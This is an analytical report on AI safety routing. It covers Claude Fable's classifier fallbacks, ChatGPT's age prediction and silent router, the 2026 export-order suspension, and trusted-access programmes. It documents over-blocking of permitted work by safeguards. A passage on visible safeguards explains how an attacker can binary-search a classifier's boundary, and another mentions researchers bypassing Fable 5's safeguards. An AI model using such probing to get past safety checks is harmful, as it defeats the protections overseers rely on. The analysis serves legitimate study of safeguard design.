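The next large change was in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, describes a two-stage check. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which examines it. The two results together determine whether the traffic is blocked.

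Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks than Fable 5, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin. Anthropic still expected significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, partly because it now let anyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program. It continued to block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code, while defenders usually have it.

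Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect an average of about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. This figure combines the rule change with any improvement in the classifier. If a company redefines a kind of work as allowed, blocks fall even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders. Fewer interventions still help engineers who get to keep using Fable, but the figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles the work that remains guarded.

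To test the safeguards on harmless security work, Anthropic took cybersecurity-related traffic from two earlier Opus models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as those fixing known flaws or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. The real difference for defenders could be larger or smaller, because the test would have left out any defensive session that the language model mistook for an attack. The classifiers caught essentially everything harmful in Anthropic's own test set.

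Safeguards can also affect programmers who are not doing security work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Mythos is available only through trusted access programmes. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reported 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that fired on unrelated tasks.

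If that explanation accounts for the whole gap, the safeguards must have affected at least 5.1% of the tasks. The true share was probably higher, because Opus 4.8 would have solved some of the tasks it took over. Chance differences between runs could also explain part of the gap. Still, the result roughly indicates how often a programmer might encounter the safeguards on difficult work, and does so better than an average over all sessions.

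Some harmless software triggers the protection against distillation instead. Developers often ask a model to fill in a "reasoning" field before answering, so that they can check how it reached its answer. The classifier can treat this as an attempt to copy the model's private reasoning. These refusals have no fallback, so Anthropic advises developers to reword the instruction to ask for a short explanation. Machine-learning engineers face a further filter on requests that could help build competing AI models.

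### Fable 5.2 and the remaining fallbacks

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early testing across the Claude app, Claude Code and Cowork (Anthropic's tool for office work), it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before.

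These three percentages also give a rough idea of which subject caused more blocks. Let c be cybersecurity's share of the blocks under Fable 5.1, and assume that biology accounted for the rest:

0.60c + 0.40(1 − c) = 0.55, so c = 0.75

About three-quarters of the blocks were therefore for cybersecurity. After the reductions, the share would be about two-thirds. The estimate is sensitive to rounding and ignores the smaller categories, but it suggests that by autumn, people working with software encountered more blocks in total than people with biology questions. A typical programmer may not have lost Fable more often than a typical biologist, however, because far more sessions may involve programming.

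The successive revisions helped some users much more than others:

| User | Typical request | Fable 5 at launch | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Understanding symptoms or lab results | Biology filter at its widest | Far fewer fallbacks |
| Student | Elementary biology | Frequent fallbacks | Far fewer fallbacks |
| Clinician | Diagnosis and treatment | Depended heavily on the question | More clinical support |
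| Biologist or drug developer | Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | Fallback to Opus 5 |
| Defensive security engineer | Finding flaws in source code | Often blocked | Allowed |
| Penetration tester, who attacks systems with the owner's permission | Writing and running exploits | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | Fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| Programmer | Secure coding, fixing known flaws | Some false positives | Fewer false positives |

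A more accurate classifier would not help biologists and penetration testers much, because Anthropic intends to block a large part of their work. They need either a rule change or permission to use Mythos. Students and patients benefited from better classification because Anthropic had never regarded their questions as dangerous in themselves.

Penetration testers also get an older fallback model than biologists do. Tests of hacking ability triggered Fable 5.1's classifiers so consistently that Anthropic treated the model's performance there as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. Anthropic advised people whose security work Fable blocks to use Opus 5 through its vetting programme.

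### OpenAI's coding models

OpenAI also sends some cybersecurity traffic to less capable models. On deliberately difficult test cases, the slower classifier for GPT-5.3-Codex caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have caught, and 37.1% of its flags were correct. These two figures don't determine its false-positive rate. If guarded prompts made up a share g of the test, the proportion of other prompts that it flagged was

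0.778 × (62.9 / 37.1) × g / (1 − g)

That gives 1.3% if one prompt in 100 was guarded and 15% if one in ten was. The published results fit both rates, though an engineer would find the first a minor nuisance and the second a serious obstacle.

Flags can also affect a security engineer's other work. When GPT-5.6 extends its additional check to a whole account, the engineer could face delays on unrelated tasks, such as drafting a report. A count of flagged cybersecurity requests would not include these delays.

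## Users whose age, nationality or profession is unknown

Most requests contain nothing that establishes the user's age, citizenship or job, whereas a classifier that checks a biology question can at least examine the question itself. A provider that applies different rules to different people therefore has to guess from indirect signals or ask for proof. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly treated users whose status is still unknown as members of the restricted group.

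### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026, with the EU to follow some weeks later. The system considers the account's age, its usual hours of activity, how usage changes over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about. The prediction can override a stated date of birth. It can also change, so an account that its owner has used as an adult for months can move to the under-18 version, now called ChatGPT for Teens.

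When OpenAI announced that it would default to the under-18 experience if it was unsure of a user's age, it explained that it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom. In terms of the threshold formula, OpenAI considers giving a minor the adult version a much worse mistake than giving an adult the teen version.

ChatGPT for Teens reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, its Atlas browser also hides explicit search links by default for teens, and its video app Sora filters more content. Teen accounts also have no ads. The restrictions could seriously hinder a novelist drafting a murder scene, but someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets might never notice them.

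A wrong age prediction could matter more in a crisis. Under its 2025 plan, OpenAI might involve law enforcement in rare cases when a user it identified as under 18 was in acute distress. The same policy could apply to an adult whom the system mistook for a teenager.

### Error rates and flagged adults

OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction is imperfect, but its two announcements and its help page don't say how often adults are mistaken for teenagers or teenagers for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that a number of adult subscribers had ended up in the teen version. Complaints like these prove that the mistake happens, but they can't show how often. They also can't be used to estimate the opposite mistake, because a teenager with an adult account has little reason to complain.

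An invented example shows which figures would be needed. Suppose 10% of accounts belong to minors, and the system flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults. Out of 1,000 accounts:

| | Minors | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as under 18 | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The system wrongly flags only one adult in 20, yet one in three flagged accounts belongs to an adult. If minors held 5% of the accounts instead of 10%, slightly more than half of the flagged accounts would belong to adults at the same error rates. Calculating how many flags are mistakes therefore requires the share of accounts held by minors as well as both error rates.

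Counting the people who prove they are adults doesn't give OpenAI a fair estimate of how often it misjudges users' ages. Wrongly flagged adults have the strongest reason to verify their age, while minors in the adult version have a reason to avoid it. Some flagged adults will also accept the restrictions or leave instead of verifying.

### Which adults the system is likely to flag

The best-supported guess is that new accounts are more likely to get the more cautious model. OpenAI lists account age among its signals, and a new account has little history for the system to examine, so the rule about incomplete information is more likely to apply. But OpenAI hasn't published the weight of each signal or the flag rates for new and old accounts.

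The 5% average in the example could easily hide such a difference. If one adult account in ten were new, the system could flag 30% of the new accounts and about 2.2% of the others and still flag 5% overall. New accounts would make up 60% of the mistakes. An adult who joins ChatGPT late or replaces a lost account would be about 14 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as an established user.

Other explanations have less support. TechRadar suggested that late-night use and questions on subjects that interest teenagers might cause errors. OpenAI does use activity times and topics, so a teacher preparing lessons or a parent helping with homework could resemble a pupil. But OpenAI has published nothing showing that either group is flagged more often.

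The idea that writing style affects the age estimate is even more speculative. Before the rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT will guess if you’re a teen* imagined a 27-year-old who gets the teen version for typing like a moody high schooler, and suggested that emoji preferences might count too. OpenAI's lists of signals don't mention style or emoji, but they give examples and may be incomplete. If style did count, the system could also misjudge adults who write informally or are still learning the language, though this too is conjecture.

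### Proving one's age

An adult can leave the teen version by completing an age check in the account settings, run by Persona, an identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. In Italy it may require both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account after a successful check, but anyone who can't complete the check is still subject to it.

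In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would always have "a fast, simple way" to restore full access, but the help page qualifies this. Adults reclassified by an updated prediction are told they can verify their age at any time, while people in other situations are told to check whether their account offers the option. According to the page, a fault in the mobile apps also shows the option to some people who can't use it.

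The document must be valid and show a full name, a date of birth and a clear photo. Persona lists residency permits and employment authorisation cards as common examples, which should help migrants without a local driving licence. An adult whose only ID is an expired passport has to rely on the selfie. OpenAI tells people who can't take a selfie to use a document instead, but on the same page it says the document check compares a selfie with the photo on the document. It is unclear how someone without a working camera would pass the check.

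Some people can complete the check but don't want to. TechRadar quotes one Reddit user who would rather delete their account than send a selfie. Anonymous comments can't show how common this attitude is, but people who refuse the check don't benefit from an appeal that requires it.

Unequal access to the appeal can create a disparity even if the original prediction doesn't. Suppose the system wrongly flags 5% of adults in each of two groups. If 90% of flagged adults in the first group successfully verify their age, 0.5% of the group's adults stay restricted. If only half do so in the second group, 2.5% stay restricted, five times the rate in the first, and auditors who checked only the predictions would miss the difference.

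### Estimating age from a face

A selfie check without an identity document estimates age from the user's face instead of their behaviour, and this estimate can also be wrong. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of six algorithms that estimate age from photographs. Accuracy varied with sex, age, region of birth and image quality, and errors were almost always larger for women than for men. On visa photos, the average error fell from 4.3 years in NIST's 2014 evaluation to 3.1 years in the 2024 one. NIST compared regions of birth, not skin tones, and its results aren't error rates for ChatGPT's selfie check.

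A calculation shows whom a difference in accuracy would affect. Assume that age estimates follow a bell curve centred on the person's true age and that anyone whose estimate is at least 18 passes. Compare a group with an average error of 3.1 years with a group whose average error is 4 years:

| True age | Adults who fail, average error 3.1 years | Adults who fail, average error 4 years |
|---|---|---|
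| 20 | 30% | 35% |
| 25 | 4% | 8% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

In each group, most failures happen among people barely over 18. But the ratio between the groups' failure rates grows with age, because a 30-year-old fails only if the estimate is far off, and errors that large are much more common in the second group.

A cautious service might require a higher age estimate to keep 17-year-olds from passing. If it required an estimate of at least 21, about 15% of 25-year-olds in the first group and 21% in the second would fail and then need a document. The selfie is therefore least dependable for young adults, and those without an accepted document could have no other way to prove their age.

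### The June 2026 suspension

OpenAI's age prediction system estimates the user's age for each account. Anthropic had no comparable estimate of users' nationality when the US Commerce Department ordered it, on 12 June 2026, to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reports that the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time.

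Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the directive covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department's letter. The order applied even to Anthropic employees who were not US citizens (Fortune, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

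The US directive told Anthropic to halt access for foreigners, not Americans. But Anthropic said it couldn't separate users by nationality in real time, so it would "abruptly disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all our customers" (statement reproduced in Pluboard's *US orders Anthropic to halt foreigners access to its advanced models*, 2026). Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic might already have had customers' billing addresses or the locations of their internet connections, but these would not have shown whom the order covered, because it barred a French engineer in Boston but not an American in Paris. Letting even one foreign national through would have violated the federal order, and Anthropic had no reliable evidence of any customer's nationality, so it treated every customer as a possible foreign national.

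Anthropic turned the models off altogether instead of judging individual requests, so this was not safety routing in the strict sense. But the case shows what happens when missing information triggers a restriction and nobody can supply it in time. Users of all nationalities lost access equally, and for Americans the loss was entirely a side effect.

Identity checks would have reduced the number of people affected but made the burden less equal. Americans with a passport could have regained access, while Americans without documents and all foreigners would have stayed locked out. Businesses would have had to make similar distinctions among their staff. The law firm Steptoe observed that global firms might have to use citizenship instead of role to decide which lawyers may use which tools.

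Anthropic never had to solve the nationality problem for Fable 5. According to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, Anthropic said the government's concerns followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. After the government lifted the restrictions, Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, and access again depended on the request's content rather than the user's nationality.

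Nationality still mattered for Mythos 5. Before the suspension, Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted Mythos partners, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that when Mythos 5 came back, the company restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Being vetted as a security organisation was not enough to restore access for partners elsewhere.

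### Trusted access for security professionals

If Fable blocks a security professional's work, they can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a trusted access programme for security work. Until October 2026, the programme had a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three levels and includes recent Mythos models. Since Mythos and Fable share the same underlying model, an approved user can get Fable's abilities by choosing Mythos.

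| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum number of users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

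Independent researchers, volunteer open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply as individuals. They need a paid plan, a description of their work and a physical identity document, and they may have to take a selfie. This route is fairly open, but it leads only to Defense Access, so a self-employed penetration tester can't apply as an individual for the level that covers penetration testing.

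An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one strong credential, such as a recognised accreditation, full membership of an international association of incident-response teams, or recent credit for discovering a publicly listed vulnerability. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent work document or client reference. A one-person firm can't meet the two-tester requirement. It could still qualify with recent credit in the firm's own name for discovering a publicly listed vulnerability, but a capable tester whose work is confidential might have no public credit.

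An in-house team at a large company already has much of the evidence. It can submit the cybersecurity section of the company's annual report or a standard security certificate, along with details of its members and their work. Organisations seeking this level must also attest that they run background checks, use company-controlled devices and limit outgoing network traffic. These controls matter because a stolen account that can be used to write exploits would be valuable to a criminal. They also cost a small firm more per employee than they cost a bank that has had them for years.

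A firm that uses Claude in work for clients needs further approval from Anthropic for each service. If its staff use Claude to test a client's systems, the client may receive the finished report but can't prompt the model. A small business that outsources its security therefore benefits only through its supplier, and only if Anthropic has approved that supplier's service.

Good credentials don't guarantee acceptance. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed an organisation's legal environment among the factors in its decisions, including the risk that the organisation could be compelled to share its access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. For Specialized Access, it reviews every applicant in depth with the US government. A firm's country can therefore affect its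 access even when its identity and profession are certain.

Organisations that qualify for a lower level of access receive it while Anthropic reviews the rest of their application. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Approved users may still find some permitted work blocked. The programme leaves biology safeguards in place, so a researcher who studies attacks on laboratory equipment could have permission for the security part of the work but still be blocked from the biology part.

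OpenAI's counterpart is Trusted Access for Cyber, introduced in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. At launch, individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could make one request to their OpenAI representative for a whole team. Researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only programme. Independent testers had no company to request access for them, so they had to seek approval themselves.

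### Access for biologists

Biologists waited longer for a comparable route. In August 2026, Anthropic said it was working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and that it had enrolled the first participants. By November, researchers could apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program, and Mythos 5.2 was available to vetted organisations. Independent biologists have no route as clear as the individual application for Defense Access.

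The free and discounted subscriptions that Anthropic offers scientists also depend on the applicant's institution. Applicants must lead a research group as a principal investigator, or hold an equivalent position, at an academic or nonprofit institution. Once verified, they can add other researchers in their lab. A doctoral student can join through a supervisor but can't apply alone, and a biologist at a small biotechnology company doesn't qualify. The subscriptions don't unlock professional biology on Fable, so the rule affects price and usage limits more than safety routing.

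### The effect on people who stay unverified

Trusted access can also leave people outside it worse off. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 requests to write exploits, ten of them harmful, so the average risk is 1%. A vetting programme then approves the senders of 600 harmless requests, and the provider handles those requests separately. The remaining 400 requests include the same ten harmful ones, so their average risk is 2.5%.

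If the provider recalibrates its classifier to this smaller pool, an independent tester's request will get a higher score than before, although neither the tester nor the request has changed. With a threshold of 2%, a classifier that used only the subject of a request would have let all 1,000 requests through before the programme began, but would divert all 400 that remained afterwards. The provider would catch the ten harmful requests, but it would also send 390 harmless ones to the fallback model because their senders were not in the programme.

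## What being switched costs: answer quality, notice and trust

The 390 harmless requests in that example would still get answers, and what their senders lose depends on which model answers. For Claude Fable 5.2, that model is still Opus 5 for biology requests and the older Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests.

### The gap between Fable 5.2 and its fallback models

Anthropic's product page compares Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5, which isn't the fallback model for either subject. Opus 5 appears in the table that Anthropic published with Fable 5.1 in September, and three tests are in both tables:

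| Test | Type of work | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 51.4% | 26.9% | 24.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research with software tools | 74.6% | 29.0% | 45.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 74.2% | 63.6% | 10.6 |

The two tables seem comparable, because Fable 5.1 has the same score in both on the first two tests and nearly the same on the third. On AutomationBench, the closest of the three to ordinary office work, Fable 5.2 scores almost twice as high as Opus 5. The gap is much smaller on exam questions. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement for the original Fable 5 that the model's lead grew with the length and complexity of the task, so a person with one quick question probably loses less from being switched than someone who hands over a week's project.

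Most of the gap between Fable and Opus 5 opened in the autumn of 2026. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the original Fable 5 scored 24.7%, slightly below Opus 5, though the difference could be chance. Fable 5.1 then scored 52.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. By this measure, a biologist who was switched to Opus 5 in August lost nothing, but by November the fallback was still Opus 5, and a biologist who was switched got a far weaker model than other users had.

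The gap in cybersecurity is harder to estimate because the November table leaves out Opus 4.8. In launch scores compiled by R&D World (2026), the original Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 80.0% to 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks, but only by 85.0% to 83.4% on a test of operating a computer. Fable has improved a good deal since then, so the gap in programming is probably larger now.

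A change to a classifier can lower the quality of a product even if the model stays the same. When Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension, an additional cybersecurity classifier flagged more harmless programming requests. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, Fable scored 54.8% on Mercor's software engineering test, roughly ten points less than in June. Opus 4.8, which handles the diverted requests, scored 45.3%. If the newly diverted work was typical of the test, Opus must have taken over about half the test to cause a drop that large. Scores on Mercor's professional-services tasks hardly changed, so the classifier mainly made Fable worse for programmers.

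A fallback can also affect later questions, since the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Anthropic warns on its help page that switching back may lead to another fallback, because the original request is still in the conversation. A student who asks about a toxin and then wants help with an essay in the same chat may get the weaker model for both.

Whether a fallback reduces accuracy more in some languages than in others is an open question. In the four-language experiment by Hossen and colleagues, the larger model's average advantage was about the same in every language. If the same held for safety routing, a group with twice the fallback rate would lose about twice as much accuracy overall. But the experiment used small open models, and the gap between Fable and Opus may well vary more by language.

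### When the fallback answer is as good or better

On exam-style science questions, switching to a fallback model can reduce answer quality very little. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI tested the original Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions. With Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable refused, the score was 93.18%, the second highest of any model. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, which ranked 94th. Fable can have refused at most 44.4% of the questions, and Opus added 37.6 points, so Opus must have answered at least about 85% of the refused questions correctly. These results support Anthropic's claim that a fallback is far better than a refusal, at least on this test.

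In August 2026, users could end up with a model that scored higher overall than the one they had picked. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Opus 5 a score of 61 on an index of economically useful tasks compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 60 for Fable 5. Opus 5 also cost less per task. However, it hallucinated more often, stating false things as fact, and recalled facts less well. Those are serious weaknesses for someone asking about a drug interaction, and they may not show up in an overall score.

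Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday programming and office work, so many users might not miss Fable. However, Opus 5.5 is newer than the models used after a fallback.

The more cautious model may be the better one for a person in distress, as OpenAI concluded from its tests of reasoning models, but the user may still dislike its answers. According to The Decoder, people who had become attached to GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model with a warm and often flattering manner, complained that its successor GPT-5 was cold. For them, a safer answer in a colder tone could feel like a loss that accuracy benchmarks would not measure.

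### ChatGPT's unannounced switches

In September 2025, ChatGPT users began to notice that the model they had selected wasn't always the one replying. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Nick Turley confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. The router could switch conversations that touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle such topics with extra care. The router worked message by message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT named the active model only if the user asked.

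OpenAI had earlier described this kind of routing as a safeguard for moments of acute distress, but Turley's description covered far more conversations. The Decoder reports that a user called Lex tested the router and found that it often diverted harmless emotional or personal messages, as well as questions about the model's persona or awareness. Another model seemed to take over when a message might be asking for something illegal. One person's tests don't show how often ordinary users were switched from the model they chose.

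Many of the complaints came from paying subscribers. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn the router off. One subscriber called the model menu "basically UI theater" and argued that adults should choose the model that suits their own tolerance for risk. Nield compared the general feeling to watching television with parental controls locked on in a house without children. Other critics objected that OpenAI was blurring the line between protecting minors and restricting everyone.

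Telling users only when they ask is weak notice, because they must first suspect a switch. The router also chooses a model for each message, so the model that answers "which model is this?" might not be the one that wrote the previous reply.

In its release notes of 3 October 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, now responded to signs of distress as well as the reasoning model did. The router would therefore send sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant instead if the user had selected a model without extended reasoning. This shortened the wait, but ChatGPT still told users which model was active only if they asked.

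### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic told users about fallbacks in biology and cybersecurity from the start, but its initial policy on requests about building advanced AI models was to weaken the help without notifying users. According to the original system card for Fable 5, quoted in Willison (2026), this would apply to work such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for training large models.

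Fable itself still answered, rather than a fallback model, but Anthropic listed three ways to weaken the answer. It could alter the user's prompt before it reached Fable, use steering vectors to shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or apply a small set of additional trained weights to change its behavior. Anthropic said it was concerned that recent models could speed up the development of their successors. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it wanted a safeguard against the people most willing to break those terms.

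Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those few organisations could still be affected often. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic and received every weakened answer, Fable would have given weakened answers to 30% of their requests. The true share was probably lower if they were large AI developers that used Claude more than the average customer.

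The limits angered far more people than they could have affected. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) includes reactions from within a day of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease can also involve AI development. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly.

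The secrecy gave unaffected users a reason to worry too. At a rate of 0.03%, there are about 3,300 ordinary answers for every weakened one. If 2% of the ordinary answers are poor because the model made a mistake, users receive about 67 mistaken answers for each deliberately weakened one, and they can't tell which kind they have. A machine-learning engineer with a bad answer might spend hours looking for sabotage that never happened, or might trust a weakened answer and build on it.

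Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of restriction altogether. Anthropic kept the restriction and later extended it to Opus 5.5, which falls back to Opus 5 for such requests. On its help page for the Opus models, Anthropic promises a notice for every fallback.

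### Why visible safeguards have more false positives

Anthropic gave a practical reason for hiding the limits in a statement that Willison quoted on 11 June. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible one can target a narrower set of requests, which let Anthropic release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

An attacker can learn from a notice which side of the boundary a request fell on. For example, an attacker could order 1,000 versions of a dangerous request from most explicit to most innocent-sounding, with the boundary somewhere between them, and try the middle one. If the notice appears, the attacker moves to the more innocent half, and if it doesn't, to the more explicit half. Repeatedly halving the list this way finds the boundary in about ten attempts. The attacker can then send the most explicit version that still gets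 through.

If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker has to judge from the quality of each answer whether the safeguard has affected it. A weak answer might be an ordinary mistake, so the attacker learns less from each attempt.

A provider that shows a notice when it switches models can protect itself with a wider safety margin. That margin also diverts more harmless requests, so Anthropic's spokesperson warned that users might get more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

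The size of the increase in this case is unclear. By September, Anthropic counted AI development among the three categories with its lowest false-positive rates, along with biology and distillation. That ranking only compares categories, so it doesn't show whether the rate for AI development rose when the safeguard became visible. The ranking also leaves out harmless requests within the guarded scope.

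People whose harmless work lies near a guarded subject therefore lose their chosen model more often under a safeguard that notifies them than under a narrow hidden one. But because they know they were switched, they can reword the request, check the answer elsewhere or report a mistake. A hidden safeguard leaves fewer people worse off but gives them no way to do any of this, and nobody outside the company can verify that it is as narrow as promised.

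### Refusals, re-prompting and giving up

Experiments on how people react to refusals offer some indirect evidence about trust. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Some responses were flat refusals, and others gave general information but left out details someone could act on. The partial answers reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with the flat refusals. The user's actual motive made almost no difference.

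The reason given for a refusal also matters. *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared several styles of refusal in two studies, one about technical limits and one about policy restrictions. Participants found brief, unexplained refusals more frustrating and less useful than the other styles, and generally liked refusals that steered them towards something else the model could do.

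Both results suggest that a fallback with a clear notice should annoy people less than a bare refusal. But neither experiment tested safety routing. Participants didn't lose a model they had chosen or discover a silent substitution afterwards, and the studies didn't isolate the effect of a false accusation, such as a notice implying that an innocent question looked dangerous. The direct evidence on those points is mostly public complaints, which come from people annoyed enough to post.

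*Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2025) presents a theoretical model of what users may do after a disappointing answer. A provider has a standard model and a reasoning model and decides how to route each task. If the answer doesn't solve the task, the user can prompt again or give up. The user wants a solution without much delay, and the provider wants to keep its costs down. Their interests conflict when the better model for the user costs the provider more.

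As a simplified example, suppose the weaker model solves a task in 40% of attempts and costs the provider 1 cent per attempt, while the stronger one solves it in 80% and costs 3 cents. If the attempts are independent, a user who retries until the task is solved needs 2.5 attempts on average with the weaker model and 1.25 with the stronger one. The provider then pays 2.5 cents with the weaker model and 3.75 cents with the stronger one, so it prefers the weaker model even after paying for the repeated attempts.

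Now suppose each attempt takes a minute and a solution is worth two minutes of the user's time. The user would persist with the stronger model but give up on the weaker one, which would take 2.5 minutes on average to reach a solution. A provider that charges a flat subscription then avoids the cost of the task, at least until the user cancels. Mahmood finds that in extreme cases a provider can gain by slowing its models down, because people then use them less.

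In safety routing, the provider prefers the weaker model for safety reasons, whatever it costs to run, but the user has the same two options. Prompting again is less likely to work, because a classifier will usually flag the same words again. Anthropic advises people to edit the earlier message before they retry. An honest user who follows this advice tries one wording after another until something gets through, much as an attacker would. With GPT-5.6, repeated attempts might even extend the additional check to the whole account. People who write fluently in a language the classifier handles well are likely to find an acceptable wording sooner than people who don't.

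### Test scores that combine two models

Fallbacks also make it harder for outsiders to measure what a model can do. When independent organisations tested Fable 5 in June 2026, Opus 4.8 supplied some of the answers. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to see which model had done what. Testers who used the API had to choose between counting refusals as failures and passing the questions to Opus.

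Fable 5's scores depended on how evaluators counted fallback answers. Artificial Analysis included them, and Fable 5 ranked first on its index with 64.9 points. Fallbacks occurred on roughly 8% of the tasks in that index, mostly science questions. Vals AI published scores both ways. Counting refusals as failures instead of including fallbacks lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its science score fell sharply, as the GPQA result shows.

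Long tasks were harder to classify because a switch could happen partway through. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work with tools, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while Opus 4.8 scored 15.8% in the same comparison. When Opus took over from Fable, the pass rate was 17.6%. The lower pass rate after a switch can't be attributed entirely to Opus, because the tasks that triggered the safeguards may have been harder or easier than the rest.

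Anthropic's tables also mix scoring rules. In the September comparison, Fable 5 got a zero on AutomationBench whenever the safeguards intervened, but on most other tests an Opus model finished the task. Those zeros may explain part of Opus 5's ten-point lead over Fable 5 on AutomationBench.

Testing Mythos would measure ability more cleanly, but most people can't use it. Testing Fable with its safeguards on measures the product people get, but the result can go out of date whenever Anthropic retrains a classifier, as Mercor found in July. Because the fallbacks cluster in a few subjects, a single score is least informative for people who work in those subjects. A chemist who chose Fable 5 for its score of 64.9 would have been relying on a result based mostly on other fields, and the chemistry answers included in it may have come largely from Opus.

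## How to measure the disparity

To find out which groups of users most often lose their chosen model over a harmless request, an auditor has to count errors separately for each group and then estimate how much each error harms the user. Outsiders can do part of this with an ordinary developer account, but the rest requires records that only the provider has.

### Four quantities for each group

An audit needs both each group's false-positive rate and its miss rate, since moving the threshold improves one at the expense of the other.

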